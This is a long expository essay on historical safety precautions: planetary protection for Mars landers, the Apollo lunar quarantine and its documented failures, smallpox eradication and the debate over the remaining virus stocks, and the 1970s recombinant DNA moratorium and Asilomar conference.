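While preparing Viking, officials discussed lowering the growth factor to one in a billion. The project's studies showed that NASA would then not need to bake the landers to protect Mars. NASA baked them anyway, because the biologists wanted no more than one chance in a million that Earth microbes would get into their life-detection experiment and produce a false discovery. They assumed any microbe inside that instrument would grow. Mars therefore got its most careful protection partly because the mission's scientists needed a clean lander for their own work.

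Viking found strong oxidants in the soil and no detectable organic compounds, which made the surface look even harsher than expected. The National Research Council's *Excerpts from the 1978 Report* shows how the Space Science Board turned this into a new number. Its members concluded that no Earth organism could grow near the surface outside the polar caps, but they could not completely rule out undiscovered oases. They admitted that they knew of "no quantitative basis" for turning "extremely low" into a figure. COSPAR's rules required one, so they "reluctantly" multiplied six estimates:

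| Condition a microbe would have to meet | Estimated chance |
|---|---|
| Finding liquid water of the right kind | below 10⁻² |
| Surviving repeated freezing and thawing | below 10⁻¹ |
| Avoiding lethal ultraviolet light | below 10⁻¹ |
| Finding suitable organic compounds | far below 10⁻² |
| Avoiding powerful oxidants | far below 10⁻³ |
| Being able to live without oxygen | 10⁻¹ |

The estimated probabilities multiply to less than 10⁻¹⁰, but each estimate was a judgement. The calculation also treated the conditions as independent, though a sheltered spot with water might well also be shielded from ultraviolet light. The board recommended a ceiling of 10⁻⁸ for depths of more than six centimetres and 10⁻⁷ for the polar caps.

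### From probabilities to fixed spore limits

In 1984 COSPAR largely replaced these calculations with five categories of mission, based on the destination and what the spacecraft would do there. Mars landers belong to Category IV. In the 1990s COSPAR set the standard for an ordinary lander at Viking's cleanliness before baking, which meant no more than 300 spores per square metre and 300,000 in total.

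Current policy still follows this pattern. According to Many Worlds' *Planetary Protection is a "Wicked" Problem* (2017), a lander going somewhere thought suitable for Martian life needs treatment equivalent to Viking's baking. COSPAR calls such places special regions, and also sets stricter rules for landers that carry life-detection instruments. Mars Pathfinder, launched in 1996 without such instruments, carried about 15 spores per square metre and 29,000 in total after cleaning and partial heat treatment.

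The advantage of a fixed limit is that inspectors can check it by swabbing a spacecraft and counting spores, which they cannot do with a growth factor. But the figure of 300,000 came from what Viking's technicians had achieved by cleaning, not from what Mars could tolerate. Accepting 300,000 spores still depends on the belief that almost none of them could grow there. The standard count is also only an indicator of cleanliness, because it covers only microbes that form spores and grow in a laboratory dish.

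No one has observed Earth life spreading on Mars, but few missions could have detected it. According to Many Worlds, Viking was NASA's only formal life-detection mission on another world in the four decades up to 2017. Its two landers sampled only a few square metres, so we cannot apply the rule of three to this record to get an upper bound on the risk.

The best evidence for the forward programme is therefore how it was carried out. COSPAR set limits before anyone landed, and NASA measured the spores, heated the landers and guarded them against recontamination. Natural conditions on Mars probably provided a much wider margin of safety than these measures did. By the 1978 board's figures, the most resistant known microbes can survive no more than two and a half minutes of the ultraviolet radiation in Martian sunlight. NASA learned most of what it knows about that margin after the landers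 had left Earth, so it was right to start with strict rules and relax them later. If Mars does have a damp, sheltered oasis, a single contaminated lander there could still matter.

### Why NASA prepared for germs from the Moon

Back contamination attracted less attention until the United States decided to send people to the Moon. In 1962 Sagan warned of a remote possibility that astronauts would bring back deadly organisms. Most scientists thought the Moon was lifeless, but according to Prologue, the magazine of the US National Archives, no politician would take even a remote risk in public. NASA had no plan when Senator Margaret Chase Smith asked about one in 1963.

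In July 1964 the Space Science Board brought together NASA and the agencies responsible for public health, farming and wildlife. The National Research Council's *The Quarantine and Certification of Martian Samples* (2002) reports that they could not rule out life on the Moon. They recommended isolating the astronauts for at least three weeks and examining the rocks behind "absolute biological barriers". NASA's staff in Houston argued that the lunar surface was surely sterile. The Public Health Service disagreed and said that an effective quarantine would be worth even $50 million. It had leverage because it could refuse to let the astronauts back into the country without one.

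Some planners privately doubted that quarantine could work, though NASA said publicly that it was taking every precaution. People at the 1964 meeting assumed that any lunar microbes able to infect the Earth would eventually do so, and that isolation might only delay them until scientists had developed a vaccine. Scoles's *Cosmic luck* describes officials who thought the quarantine both necessary and futile.

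The centrepiece was the Lunar Receiving Laboratory in Houston, which cost $15.8 million. It had sealed living quarters for the crew and cabinets where technicians could handle rocks through built-in gloves. Geologists wanted higher air pressure inside to keep dirt away from the samples, but biologists wanted lower pressure so that any leak would draw air inwards, and they got their way. The biologists also planned to expose plants, animals and tissue cultures to ground-up Moon rock and watch for disease.

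### Weak points known before the launch

NASA originally planned to lift the floating capsule onto an aircraft carrier with the crew still sealed inside. In October 1966 it found that no carrier had a deck crane rated to do this in high seas, so the astronauts would have to open the hatch in the ocean. The committee overseeing the quarantine accepted the change because it expected the capsule's air system to filter out microbes on the way home. It gave little weight to lunar dust, which would settle on surfaces throughout the cabin.

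In April 1968 the committee raised the dust problem again, but NASA's Houston centre had committed to the mission plan and could do little about it. The centre decided to have the astronauts vacuum the cabin. The committee also objected that the capsule would vent air into the atmosphere at 10,000 feet. Engineers studied a filter and rejected it because it would weigh 30 pounds.

These choices followed a guideline that preserving human life should "take precedence over the maintenance of quarantine". NASA would let the astronauts out if the capsule began to sink, if a serious fire broke out in the crew's quarters, or if one of them fell too ill for the laboratory to treat. Sagan and the biologist Cyrus Levinthal saw the flaw in the last exception, since an astronaut gravely ill with a lunar disease would be the person who most needed to stay in isolation.

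The laboratory was not ready either. Inspectors listed 140 deficiencies in late 1968. In tests the following February, a filter released imitation contaminants into the car park. During a month-long rehearsal in March, containment failed in every laboratory in the building, and all the mice died. The inspection team's leader proposed a test with the bacterium that causes Q fever, because it is hardy and spreads easily through the air. NASA managers refused, fearing that an escape would sicken their staff just before the launch.

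In April, with the landing planned for July, the director of the Houston centre put a special assistant in charge of the laboratory and the quarantine procedures, according to *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a NASA history of Apollo. Technical staff thought the June rehearsal went no better than the one in March, but the laboratory's acting director, a senior manager, called it a success and certified the building.

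### Apollo 11 from splashdown to release

On 24 July 1969 the capsule vented on its way down and landed in the Pacific. A diver opened the hatch and threw in isolation suits, which the astronauts put on before climbing out. A helicopter took them to the carrier, where they entered a converted travel trailer. The ship carried the trailer to Hawaii, and a plane flew it on to Houston. According to NASA's *50 Years Ago*, the rocks reached the laboratory the day after splashdown, the crew two days after that, and the capsule at the end of the month.

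In a 2023 article in *Isis*, the environmental historian Dagomar Degroot used archives to reconstruct the quarantine. He found failures at every stage. Dust had covered the astronauts inside the lunar module and irritated their skin and lungs. The astronauts later found seawater inside their isolation suits, which suggested that the suits leaked. In Houston, the photo technician Terry Slezak picked up a film magazine and got Moon dust on his bare hand, so he and the men with him joined the quarantine.

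More failures followed almost daily:

| Date in 1969 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 July | A bag of lunar samples leaked, and a drain overflowed in the room meant for the capsule |
| 28 July | A cabinet glove ripped open on a quail cage |
| 31 July | Spacesuit gloves ruptured without warning, and two technicians went into quarantine |
| 2 August | An instrument punctured another cabinet glove |
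| 5 August | Sewer lines bubbled in a lavatory, and doctors put three men under daily observation |
| 6 August | A leaking steriliser sprayed four people with contaminated liquid |

Time's *Space* reported ten contamination alarms in nearly three weeks, most of them false, and said that 23 people were in the crew's cramped quarters. Degroot counts 24 workers exposed in all. The astronauts left quarantine in good health on 10 August, three weeks after the landing.

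The next mission, Apollo 12, had similar trouble. On 2 December a cut glove exposed people examining the mission's rocks, and 11 of them went into quarantine. Others avoided it by leaving before the guards arrived. NASA dropped the quarantine in April 1971, after tests on samples from three missions had found no life.

### Judging the Apollo quarantine

Degroot concludes that lunar microbes, had they existed, would probably have infected the astronauts and escaped into the Pacific. *After Returning From The Moon, The Apollo 11 Crew Quarantined* (Felton, 2023) quotes him as writing that "the quarantine protocol looked like a success only because it was not needed". John Rummel, a former NASA planetary protection officer, said that if the organisms had been able to reproduce in the ocean, "we would have been toast".

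The failures at sea were much worse than those in Houston. When a glove tore in the laboratory, supervisors usually knew at once and could isolate the people nearby from the city. At sea, there was no second barrier to contain what escaped through the capsule's vent and open hatch, so an organism that could live in seawater would have been loose before the laboratory's precautions began.

The programme can still be reasonably defended. Officials took an abstract argument about an unlikely danger seriously, gave agencies outside NASA a voice and spent substantial money. *Defending against hypothetical moon life during Apollo 11* notes that the biological tests did not depend on lunar life sharing Earth's chemistry, since biologists exposed many kinds of organism to lunar material and watched what happened. If the danger had been a disease that passed only between people, holding the crew for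 three weeks could have revealed it while few had been exposed. Sealing the capsule might have suffocated or drowned three astronauts to guard against something that almost certainly did not exist. Degroot thinks the engineers faced an impossible task and does not call them incompetent.

That defence is weaker for the failures that NASA had time to fix. It had known about the crane for almost three years before the flight and about the faulty sterilisers for nearly a year. According to a NASA presentation on the quarantine, one of the programme's aims was to compromise the mission's operations as little as possible. Outside experts could object, but they had little power to delay a landing that President Kennedy had promised by the end of the decade. Wolf Vishniac, a biologist representing the National Academy, complained to its president that NASA was using the programme's momentum to brush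 quarantine aside.

The Moon was lifeless, so containment did not cause the good outcome. Unlike the forward programme, the quarantine did produce evidence of how well it worked, because its staff recorded leaks of harmless dust. Those records show that it worked poorly. A large, well-funded agency repeatedly broke its own barriers within weeks, despite years of preparation.

### Mars samples in 2026

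The next serious test of controls against back contamination will probably be the return of rocks from Mars, which is much more likely than the Moon to have supported life. Lunar samples no longer need containment, but COSPAR puts any mission returning Martian samples in the restricted part of Category V, which requires containment until the material has been sterilised or tests show that it is safe to release.

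NASA's Perseverance rover has been collecting samples in Mars's Jezero Crater since 2021, but NASA has no approved mission to fetch them. The cost of its earlier plan with the European Space Agency had reached about $11 billion, and the samples would have arrived in 2040 (David 2026, *NASA’s New Mars Sample Return Effort Detailed*). Congress ended support for that programme in January 2026 (Brown 2026, *The programme to return Perseverance's rock samples from Mars was cancelled*). In November NASA announced a new study of how to retrieve the samples. The study team will start work in January 2027 and report in the winter of 2027–28.

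China may be the first to bring samples back from Mars. Werner (2026) reports in *China Plans To Return Samples From Mars In 2031* that the Tianwen-3 mission is on course to launch in 2028 and return with samples in 2031. A robotic mission avoids one of Apollo's hardest choices, between containment and the crew's safety, because engineers can keep a capsule sealed when nobody inside needs air or rescue. Mission planners would face that choice again when the first astronauts return from Mars.

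NASA and the European Space Agency had planned to receive their Mars samples in a laboratory at the highest level of biological containment, according to Silicon Canals' *When Apollo 11 splashed down in the Pacific in 1969*. NASA staff first proposed a central facility for Moon rocks in February 1964, more than five years before Apollo 11, and the facility was still unreliable when the rocks arrived. If a Mars laboratory took as long and had to be ready for 2031, work on it would already need to be under way.

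In 2002 the National Research Council drew lessons from the Houston laboratory. Many of the laboratory's worst problems came from an ambitious vacuum chamber and its built-in gloves. NASA eventually replaced the chamber with simpler cabinets full of dry nitrogen. These were easier to use, but their pressure was slightly above that of the room, so gas would have flowed out through any leak, keeping the rocks clean but exposing the staff. The council advised the designers of a Mars laboratory to keep it as simple as quarantine and cleanliness allow, and to make sure everyone who works there understands why the quarantine exists.

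Others doubt that any laboratory on Earth would be safe enough. Degroot suggests that studying Martian life on Mars would be slower and costlier but possibly safer. Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs* describes a proposal by an invasive-species specialist and a former Pentagon strategist to build a containment facility on the Moon. A leak there would not reach the Earth's oceans, but the facility would be far more complicated than the one in Houston, and its staff could carry contamination back when they returned to Earth.

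## Smallpox eradication and the virus stocks that remain

In the 1950s smallpox infected about 50 million people a year, according to *Digitization of Historical Data from Somalia’s Last Smallpox Outbreaks 1976-1977*. The severe form typically killed 16–25% of unvaccinated patients, and the mild form about 1%. In 1967 the World Health Organization (WHO) intensified its campaign to eradicate the disease, which was still established in 31 countries. The last natural case occurred in 1977.

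Unlike the first reactor and the first atomic bomb, the smallpox campaign used an old vaccine against an old disease. For most of the campaign there was plenty of room for trial and error, since a team that missed an outbreak could go back the following month. But before countries stopped vaccinating, the campaign had to be right about which case was the last. Once vaccination ends, immunity fades and children grow up with no protection. If officials stopped too soon, a hidden outbreak could spread through a population that was becoming more vulnerable every year. Governments could restart vaccination, but probably not before many people had died.

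### What four failed campaigns taught

Donald Henderson, an American physician, led WHO's campaign. In *Eradication*, Henderson points out that it was the fifth attempt to rid the world of a disease and the first to succeed. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of WHO's official history, describes the other attempts.

| Disease | Campaign began | Main method | Main obstacle |
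|---|---|---|---|
| Hookworm | 1909 | Drugs and latrines | People kept being reinfected, even where the programme ran well |
| Yellow fever | 1918 | Removing mosquito breeding sites in cities | Wild animals also carried the virus |
| Yaws | About 1955 | Penicillin for people with visible disease | Many infected people had no symptoms |
| Malaria | 1955 | Spraying houses with the insecticide DDT | Mosquitoes became resistant, and the programme was slow to adapt |

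The yellow fever campaign seemed close to success from April 1927 to March 1928, when nobody reported a case anywhere in the Americas. Then the disease reappeared in north-east Brazil and soon reached Rio de Janeiro, which had been free of it for 20 years. The campaign's staff had assumed that yellow fever could persist only in large towns, and they had no organised way of finding cases elsewhere. In 1932 they confirmed that it was also circulating among wild animals in the jungle.

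The malaria eradication campaign was a much larger failure. For 15 years it took more than a third of WHO's spending. Every country had to follow the same manual, which specified even the charts on office walls. Research nearly stopped because the campaign's leaders believed they already had the tools they needed.

Henderson's team deliberately worked differently, setting broad goals and letting countries choose how to meet them, counting cases from the beginning, and encouraging research against the wishes of senior WHO officials. The research showed that vaccination protected people much longer than textbooks said, and that no animal carried the virus.

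WHO's work on smallpox had also started badly. Its governing body, the World Health Assembly, rejected eradication as unrealistic in 1955, then adopted it in 1959 after a proposal from Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister. For the next seven years the programme had little money and depended on mass vaccination, often with poor-quality vaccine.

### A vaccine that survived the heat

Much of the vaccine used before 1967 lost its strength in warm weather, so many people who received it gained no protection. Freeze-drying solved this, and WHO insisted on testing the potency of every vaccine its programmes used. According to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history, the freeze-dried vaccine usually worked in at least 95% of people vaccinated for the first time, even after six to nine months without refrigeration.

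The bifurcated needle, an adapted sewing-machine needle whose two prongs held a single drop of vaccine, made vaccination easy. *Smallpox Eradication* notes that almost anyone could learn to use it in a few minutes and that it saved a great deal of vaccine. In the field, three people with these needles could vaccinate about as many people in a day as two people with the much more complicated jet injectors.

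A successful vaccination left a scar, so inspectors could check vaccinators' reports. In parts of western Nigeria, the number of reported vaccinations equalled 80% of the population, but surveys found scars on fewer than 40% of people.

### The immunity threshold

The case for mass vaccination rests on a calculation much like the one for Fermi's reactor. In an epidemic, the equivalent of the multiplication factor is *R*₀, the average number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. If a share *v* of the population is immune and everyone mixes evenly, each patient infects on average

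*R* = *R*₀ × (1 − *v*)

The epidemic shrinks when *R* is below 1, which requires

*v* > 1 − 1/*R*₀

Lane (2006), in *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox*, reports that a smallpox patient rarely infected as many as three others, whereas a child with measles often infected six or more. If *R*₀ is 3, the herd immunity threshold is 1 − 1/3, or 67%. But many of the people around those smallpox patients were already immune, so *R*₀ was probably higher. If half of them were immune, three infections per patient would imply an *R*₀ of 6 and a threshold of 83%.

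WHO's original target was to vaccinate 80% of the population, which would be enough for any *R*₀ below 5. Nobody had derived the target from *R*₀, however, and the official history calls it arbitrary. In 1964 an expert committee raised the target to 100% because smallpox had persisted in parts of India where the number of reported vaccinations exceeded 80% of the population. The committee overlooked studies showing that true coverage there was much lower, since vaccinators had used weak vaccine and repeatedly vaccinated the people easiest to reach.

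Smallpox could spread even where vaccination coverage was high. After a careful campaign in the Nigerian city of Abakaliki, an independent survey found that 88% of residents had been successfully vaccinated, yet 33 people caught smallpox in an outbreak soon afterwards. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* reports that a 1969 survey in Central Java, Indonesia, found that more than 95% of the province's 23 million people had been vaccinated, but that it still recorded over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among unvaccinated people.

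The formula fails here because it assumes people mix evenly. Five per cent of Central Java's population is more than a million people. If many of them live near each other, the virus can keep spreading among them no matter how well protected everyone else is.

### Vaccinating around each case

In the winter of 1966–67 William Foege, an American doctor working in eastern Nigeria, found a smallpox epidemic in Ogoja province before his main supply of vaccine had arrived. He asked local missionaries to use what little vaccine they had on people in close contact with patients. The epidemic soon ended. *House on Fire* (Foege, 2011) compares this to firefighters pouring water on the burning house and not on its neighbours. An English doctor, C. W. Dixon, had stopped an outbreak in Libya in much the same way in the 1940s, but mass vaccination remained the standard method.

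The new strategy became known as surveillance and containment. Teams searched for cases, isolated the patients, vaccinated their contacts, and watched those contacts for signs of illness. They usually vaccinated the contacts' own contacts too, in case they had missed someone.

The threshold formula also shows why this works. Suppose a patient would otherwise infect *R* people, and a team protects a share *c* of them in time. The outbreak shrinks if *R* × (1 − *c*) is below 1, so the team needs

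*c* > 1 − 1/*R*

The same threshold now applies to the people around each patient instead of the whole country. If *R* is 3, the team must protect just over two-thirds of those who would have caught the disease. It can do this by vaccinating everyone in a village, including people a mass campaign would have missed.

The number of outbreaks was also manageable. Successive cases were about two weeks apart, so an unbroken chain of infection produced at least 25 to 50 cases a year. A country with 500 cases a year therefore had no more than 10 to 20 chains to find. In India, fewer than 1% of villages were infected at any one time.

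The strategy depended on several features of smallpox:

- Patients became infectious only at about the time the rash appeared, when most were too ill to travel, and they usually infected only people who spent a long time close to them.
- The rash was so distinctive that villagers could recognise it from a picture.
- Vaccination could prevent the disease if a person received it within about three days of exposure.
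- One dose gave long-lasting protection.
- The virus had no animal host in which to survive.

Henderson thought no other disease came close to having so many advantages for eradication. A campaign could not have relied on finding patients in this way if the infection had spread before symptoms appeared.

### How much the new strategy achieved

The most impressive early result came from eastern Nigeria, which stopped transmission in five months during the upheaval that led to civil war. Vaccinators had reached only 750,000 of its 12 million people.

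That figure overstates the effect of targeted vaccination. When the intensified programme began, at least half the population of most affected countries already had vaccination scars, so the teams were adding to existing immunity. The official history concludes that mass vaccination alone would probably have eliminated smallpox from South America and most of Africa, but not from densely populated Bangladesh, India, Indonesia and Pakistan.

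West Java provided something close to an experiment. One district used only surveillance and containment, another combined this with mass vaccination, and a third completed mass vaccination first. Lane reports that the results convinced Indonesian officials that surveillance and containment was better, and the officials then helped WHO persuade India of this.

It took years to persuade others to use the method. A health official in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu described his success with it in 1968 and 1969, but other states did not copy him. In 1972 WHO's smallpox staff proposed ending mass vaccination. They knew this was too simple but thought they had to exaggerate to change national policies. By 1977 some advisers had taken the message so literally that they opposed mass vaccination in Somalia under any circumstances.

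Foege (1998), in *Confronting emerging infections*, admits that nobody knew how to eradicate smallpox when the campaign began. The campaign arrived at its central method by correcting its approach a year and a half into the work in West Africa, which a project with only one chance could not have done.

### Searching India house by house

Smallpox was hardest to eradicate in India, which had more than half a million villages. Local health workers there often hid cases because their supervisors treated each one as proof of poor vaccination. This penalty for reporting cases left the people in charge without the information they most needed.

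From 1973 the programme sent workers across India to look for patients instead of waiting for reports. They searched village by village at first, then house to house in 1974 and 1975. The programme also paid a reward for reporting a genuine case, which rose from 25 rupees to 50 and then 100 as cases became rarer. More than 250,000 people worked on the campaign, and supervisors met every month to compare results and change their plans. India had its last natural outbreak in 1975.

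Better searching could make the eradication programme appear to be failing, because it uncovered more cases. When teams in West Africa began to search actively in 1968, the number of known cases rose before it fell. In Brazil, each reported case led investigators to about 50 others, and the weekly bulletin seemed to show a growing epidemic. The apparent growth drew press attention and more government money for the programme there.

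The campaign was nearly always short of funds. From 1967 to 1973, WHO received only $79,500 in cash donations for it. In February 1976, when the only known cases were in Ethiopia, Henderson warned that money for the work there would run out in April or May. Good methods made success possible, but he later wrote that eradication succeeded "by only the narrowest of margins" and that chance events or exceptional field staff had often decided the outcome.

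### The use of coercion

The smallpox eradication campaign sometimes used coercion. Staff in crowded refugee camps withheld food until people accepted the vaccine. Police accompanied some teams to discourage resistance, and Botswana's government threatened to expel a religious group that refused. In the last years of the campaign in South Asia, some teams entered homes and vaccinated people who were physically resisting.

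The official history defends coercion as occasionally necessary and effective, but it also describes cases where coercion made the work harder. Fines in India led to long court cases without persuading more people to accept vaccination. When health officers forced patients into hospital, families hid the sick, which undermined a strategy that depended on people reporting cases among their neighbours and children. In West Africa, where people had learned that patients sent to smallpox hospitals usually died, teams began to isolate patients at home in the care of their relatives.

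### Proving that smallpox was gone

The last person known to have caught smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977 and recovered. WHO then had to show that no undiscovered cases remained anywhere. The yellow fever campaign had already shown that a year without reported cases did not prove a disease was gone.

WHO required at least two years of thorough searching after a country's last known case before it would accept that smallpox was gone. Local teams searched houses, kept registers of rumours and sent samples from suspicious cases of chickenpox to laboratories. They also examined children for pockmarks, because a scarred child born after the supposed last case would show that the virus had still been spreading. In 1978 WHO offered $1,000 to anyone who reported a genuine case. International commissions that included experts from outside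 the programme then visited the countries and checked the evidence.

A rough calculation shows why two years was a reasonable period. With a new case every two weeks, a surviving chain of infection would have produced at least 52 cases in that time. If searchers had a chance *d* of discovering each case, the chance that they would miss all of them was

(1 − *d*)⁵²

Before the campaign, Nigeria's health system reported only about 5% of its smallpox cases. Even at that rate, a chain of transmission would have had only about a 7% chance of staying hidden for two years. At a 10% reporting rate, the chance falls to about one in 240. This calculation assumes that each case has an independent chance of discovery, which would not be true in a remote area that no searcher visited, so it mattered that teams searched for cases instead of waiting for clinics to report them.

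Vaccination had already declined in many countries, and the fading immunity also helped, because any surviving virus would have spread more easily and been easier to find.

A global commission concluded in December 1979 that smallpox had been eradicated, and the World Health Assembly declared it eradicated on 8 May 1980. No natural case has appeared in the more than 46 years since, even though most of the world's population now has no immunity. This is very strong evidence that the commission was right.

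### The Birmingham infection of 1978

Janet Parker, the last person to die of smallpox, caught it after the disease had disappeared from nature. She was a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham in England and worked on the floor above a laboratory where researchers grew the virus. She fell ill in the summer of 1978 and died that September. Health officials traced and vaccinated her contacts, and the only other person infected was her mother, who survived. Henry Bedson, the head of the laboratory, killed himself while Parker was ill.

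An official inquiry led by the microbiologist R. A. Shooter concluded that the virus had probably travelled by air through a poorly maintained service duct. The government prosecuted the university for breaching safety law, but the court acquitted it after several experts testified that this route was unlikely. Nobody has established how Parker became infected.

There had been a warning in 1966, when an outbreak of the mild form of smallpox began with another photographer at the same medical school, which already had a smallpox laboratory.

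WHO had been asking laboratories to destroy their stocks or transfer them to a few secure sites. Parker's death made this more urgent. By the end of 1983 only two laboratories were still known to hold the virus, one in the United States and one in the Soviet Union. Today WHO authorises two repositories, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory in Siberia.

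### Whether to destroy the remaining virus

In 1994 a WHO committee of ten experts unanimously favoured destroying both stocks. Kreeger reports in *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists* that the committee thought an accidental outbreak or a biological attack could harm humanity more than research on the live virus would benefit it, and that scientists had other ways to study the virus. The 1978 Birmingham outbreak supports the first part of this argument. An escape today would be much more dangerous than it was then, because far fewer people are immune.

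Scientists who wanted to keep the virus argued that they needed it to develop and test drugs, vaccines and diagnostics. Nobody could be sure that the two official stocks were the only ones, and a government that had destroyed its own samples might be less able to respond if someone else released the virus. The World Health Assembly had planned to destroy the stocks in June 1999, but that year it postponed their destruction so that research could continue.

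In July 2014 a US government scientist found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold-storage room at the National Institutes of Health, near Washington. They apparently dated from the 1950s, and tests showed that two of them still contained live virus. The official list of stocks had been wrong for decades, even in one of the two countries responsible for guarding the virus. The commissions could look for smallpox in people because it caused a visible rash, but they had no comparable sign to look for when the virus was stored in a freezer.

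Destroying the two remaining stocks would no longer guarantee that the virus was gone for ever, because scientists can now build some viruses from their published genetic sequences. WHO advisers noted in 2021 that a laboratory in one country had rebuilt the virus that causes COVID-19 before any case had been reported there. The smallpox genome is much larger, but it is also public. Destroying the stocks would still remove the risk of an escape from the laboratories that hold them. The ability to rebuild viruses also weakens the case for keeping the stocks, since scientists might be able to recreate the virus in an emergency.

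So far the governments have chosen to keep the stocks. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee's members agreed by consensus that research on the virus still helps in preparing for smallpox and responding to mpox, a related disease. In 2024 the World Health Assembly endorsed keeping the stocks, and it plans to review the question by 2029.

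## Recombinant DNA: a pause, containment and later relaxation

By the early 1970s molecular biologists had learned to join genes from different species, but they did not know whether any of the new combinations would be dangerous. In July 1974 some of the leading researchers asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments. The pause lasted about seven months. Work then resumed under strict rules, which the US government relaxed over the next few years as the feared diseases failed to appear.

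### How recombinant DNA works

Recombinant DNA is DNA that a researcher has joined from two sources. Talbot describes the basic method in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, separate from their main chromosome. A restriction enzyme, a protein that cuts DNA at a particular sequence, opens the loop. The researcher also cuts up the DNA of another organism, such as a frog, with an enzyme. When the researcher mixes the two, some loops close again with a piece of frog DNA inside. Bacteria can take up these loops and copy them every time they divide, so one cell can grow into a colony with billions of copies of a frog gene.

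The inserted DNA is usually one gene or less, and the bacterium already has thousands of its own. The method lets biologists study genes one at a time. If the new gene works in the bacteria, they may produce a useful protein such as insulin, or possibly a harmful one.

### The experiment that Paul Berg gave up

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was studying SV40 to understand how genes work in animal cells. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters and can make human cells in a dish look cancerous. Berg's graduate student Janet Mertz planned to join SV40 DNA to a plasmid and put the combined DNA into the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which would copy it.

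In June 1971 Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, phoned Berg to object. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Pollack feared that bacteria carrying cancer genes could spread from a laboratory worker to the public. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes him calling the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Fredrickson ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, when it wrote its rules for this work.

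At first Berg saw no real danger, but some scientists he consulted thought researchers should not go beyond a certain point until they knew more. He postponed the experiment before the end of 1971. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that Berg's group still joined SV40 DNA to bacterial DNA in a test tube but did not put the result into living cells. When Mertz found a much easier way to make such molecules in 1972, she sterilised them instead of testing whether bacteria would copy them.

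SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines, and data on several million recipients showed no change in cancer rates, though biologists wanted a longer study. When Berg had his laboratory staff tested for antibodies to the virus, the tests showed that all of them had been exposed. None fell ill, but ordinary laboratory practice was not keeping the virus away from the people who handled it.

### From a telephone call to a moratorium

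In January 1973 Berg and others gathered about 100 scientists at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to discuss the dangers of tumour viruses. Many laboratories still worked with viruses on open benches, and staff moved liquids by sucking them into glass tubes. Francis Black of Yale argued that even five or ten deaths might be acceptable in exchange for progress against cancer. James Watson, one of the discoverers of DNA's structure, replied that the dead could easily include people who had no part in the work.

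That June, at a conference in New Hampshire, Herbert Boyer described experiments he had done with Stanley Cohen of Stanford. They had used a single enzyme to join two plasmids and grown the result in *E. coli*. The enzyme left "sticky ends" that attached to any other DNA cut the same way, so researchers could now combine almost any two pieces. The participants voted to send the National Academy of Sciences a letter asking it to look into the risks, and *Science* published the letter in September.

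The easier method quickly attracted newcomers. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) describes Berg taking calls from scientists who wanted materials for alarming experiments but had not thought about the hazards. By October a student from Berg's laboratory, working with Boyer and Cohen, had grown frog DNA in bacteria.

The Academy asked Berg to lead a committee. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment:

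- giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it;
- joining DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA.

They asked colleagues to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial DNA, but did not ask them to stop, so the pause was narrow. They also proposed an NIH advisory committee, and an international meeting early in 1975 to decide what to do next.

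### Asilomar, February 1975

About 150 scientists from more than a dozen countries met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975, with 16 journalists attending. They had many possible hazards to consider, including that gut bacteria might acquire cancer genes, drug resistance or the ability to digest cellulose. *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010) also describes a subtler worry, that bacteria carrying the gene for an animal protein could provoke an immune response that would also attack a person's natural *E. coli* and seriously weaken them.

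Few of those present knew much about infectious disease, and Ephraim Anderson, a British expert on gut infections, later called them "a bunch of innocents abroad". When he asked one panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics, they sheepishly admitted to little experience.

The most useful new idea came from Sydney Brenner, a biologist at Cambridge in England, who promoted "biological containment". Researchers would work with bacteria and viruses too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so an escape would do no harm. One group worked through that night and had a design for a safer virus by morning.

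The following evening, lawyers explained how the scientists might be liable if somebody was hurt. The organisers then worked through the night on a statement proposing that most research resume under precautions that matched its estimated risk, and that some experiments remain off limits. Berg put it to a vote as the lunch bell rang, and only four or five people voted against it. They included Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter and now regretted it, and Joshua Lederberg, who had pressed for strict planetary protection in the 1950s but feared that these recommendations would become law. Cohen also voted no, complaining that he had not seen the final wording. Anderson had doubts too, but voted yes because he had not had time to consider everything and so could not be completely negative.

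The NIH's new advisory committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules. Full guidelines followed in June 1976.

### Who obeyed, and a laboratory that did not

Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, the study MIRI commissioned, concludes that researchers universally heeded the moratorium. Nobody inspected laboratories, so this means only that no violation is known. Compliance was likely because the people asking for the pause were leaders of a small field, some were giving up experiments of their own, and the pause was short and covered only some of the work. Funders also helped. The French government's research agency, for example, applied the same limits when it reviewed grants in the summer of 1974.

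After 1976 the guidelines were enforced mainly through money, because a university that broke them could lose its NIH funding. Private companies did not have to follow the guidelines, but Grace reports that they widely did. They had an incentive to comply while Congress was considering legislation. Some also looked for ways around the restrictions. Cloning natural human DNA required the most secure type of laboratory, so Boyer's company, Genentech, had chemists build an artificial insulin gene, which the rules treated as less risky.

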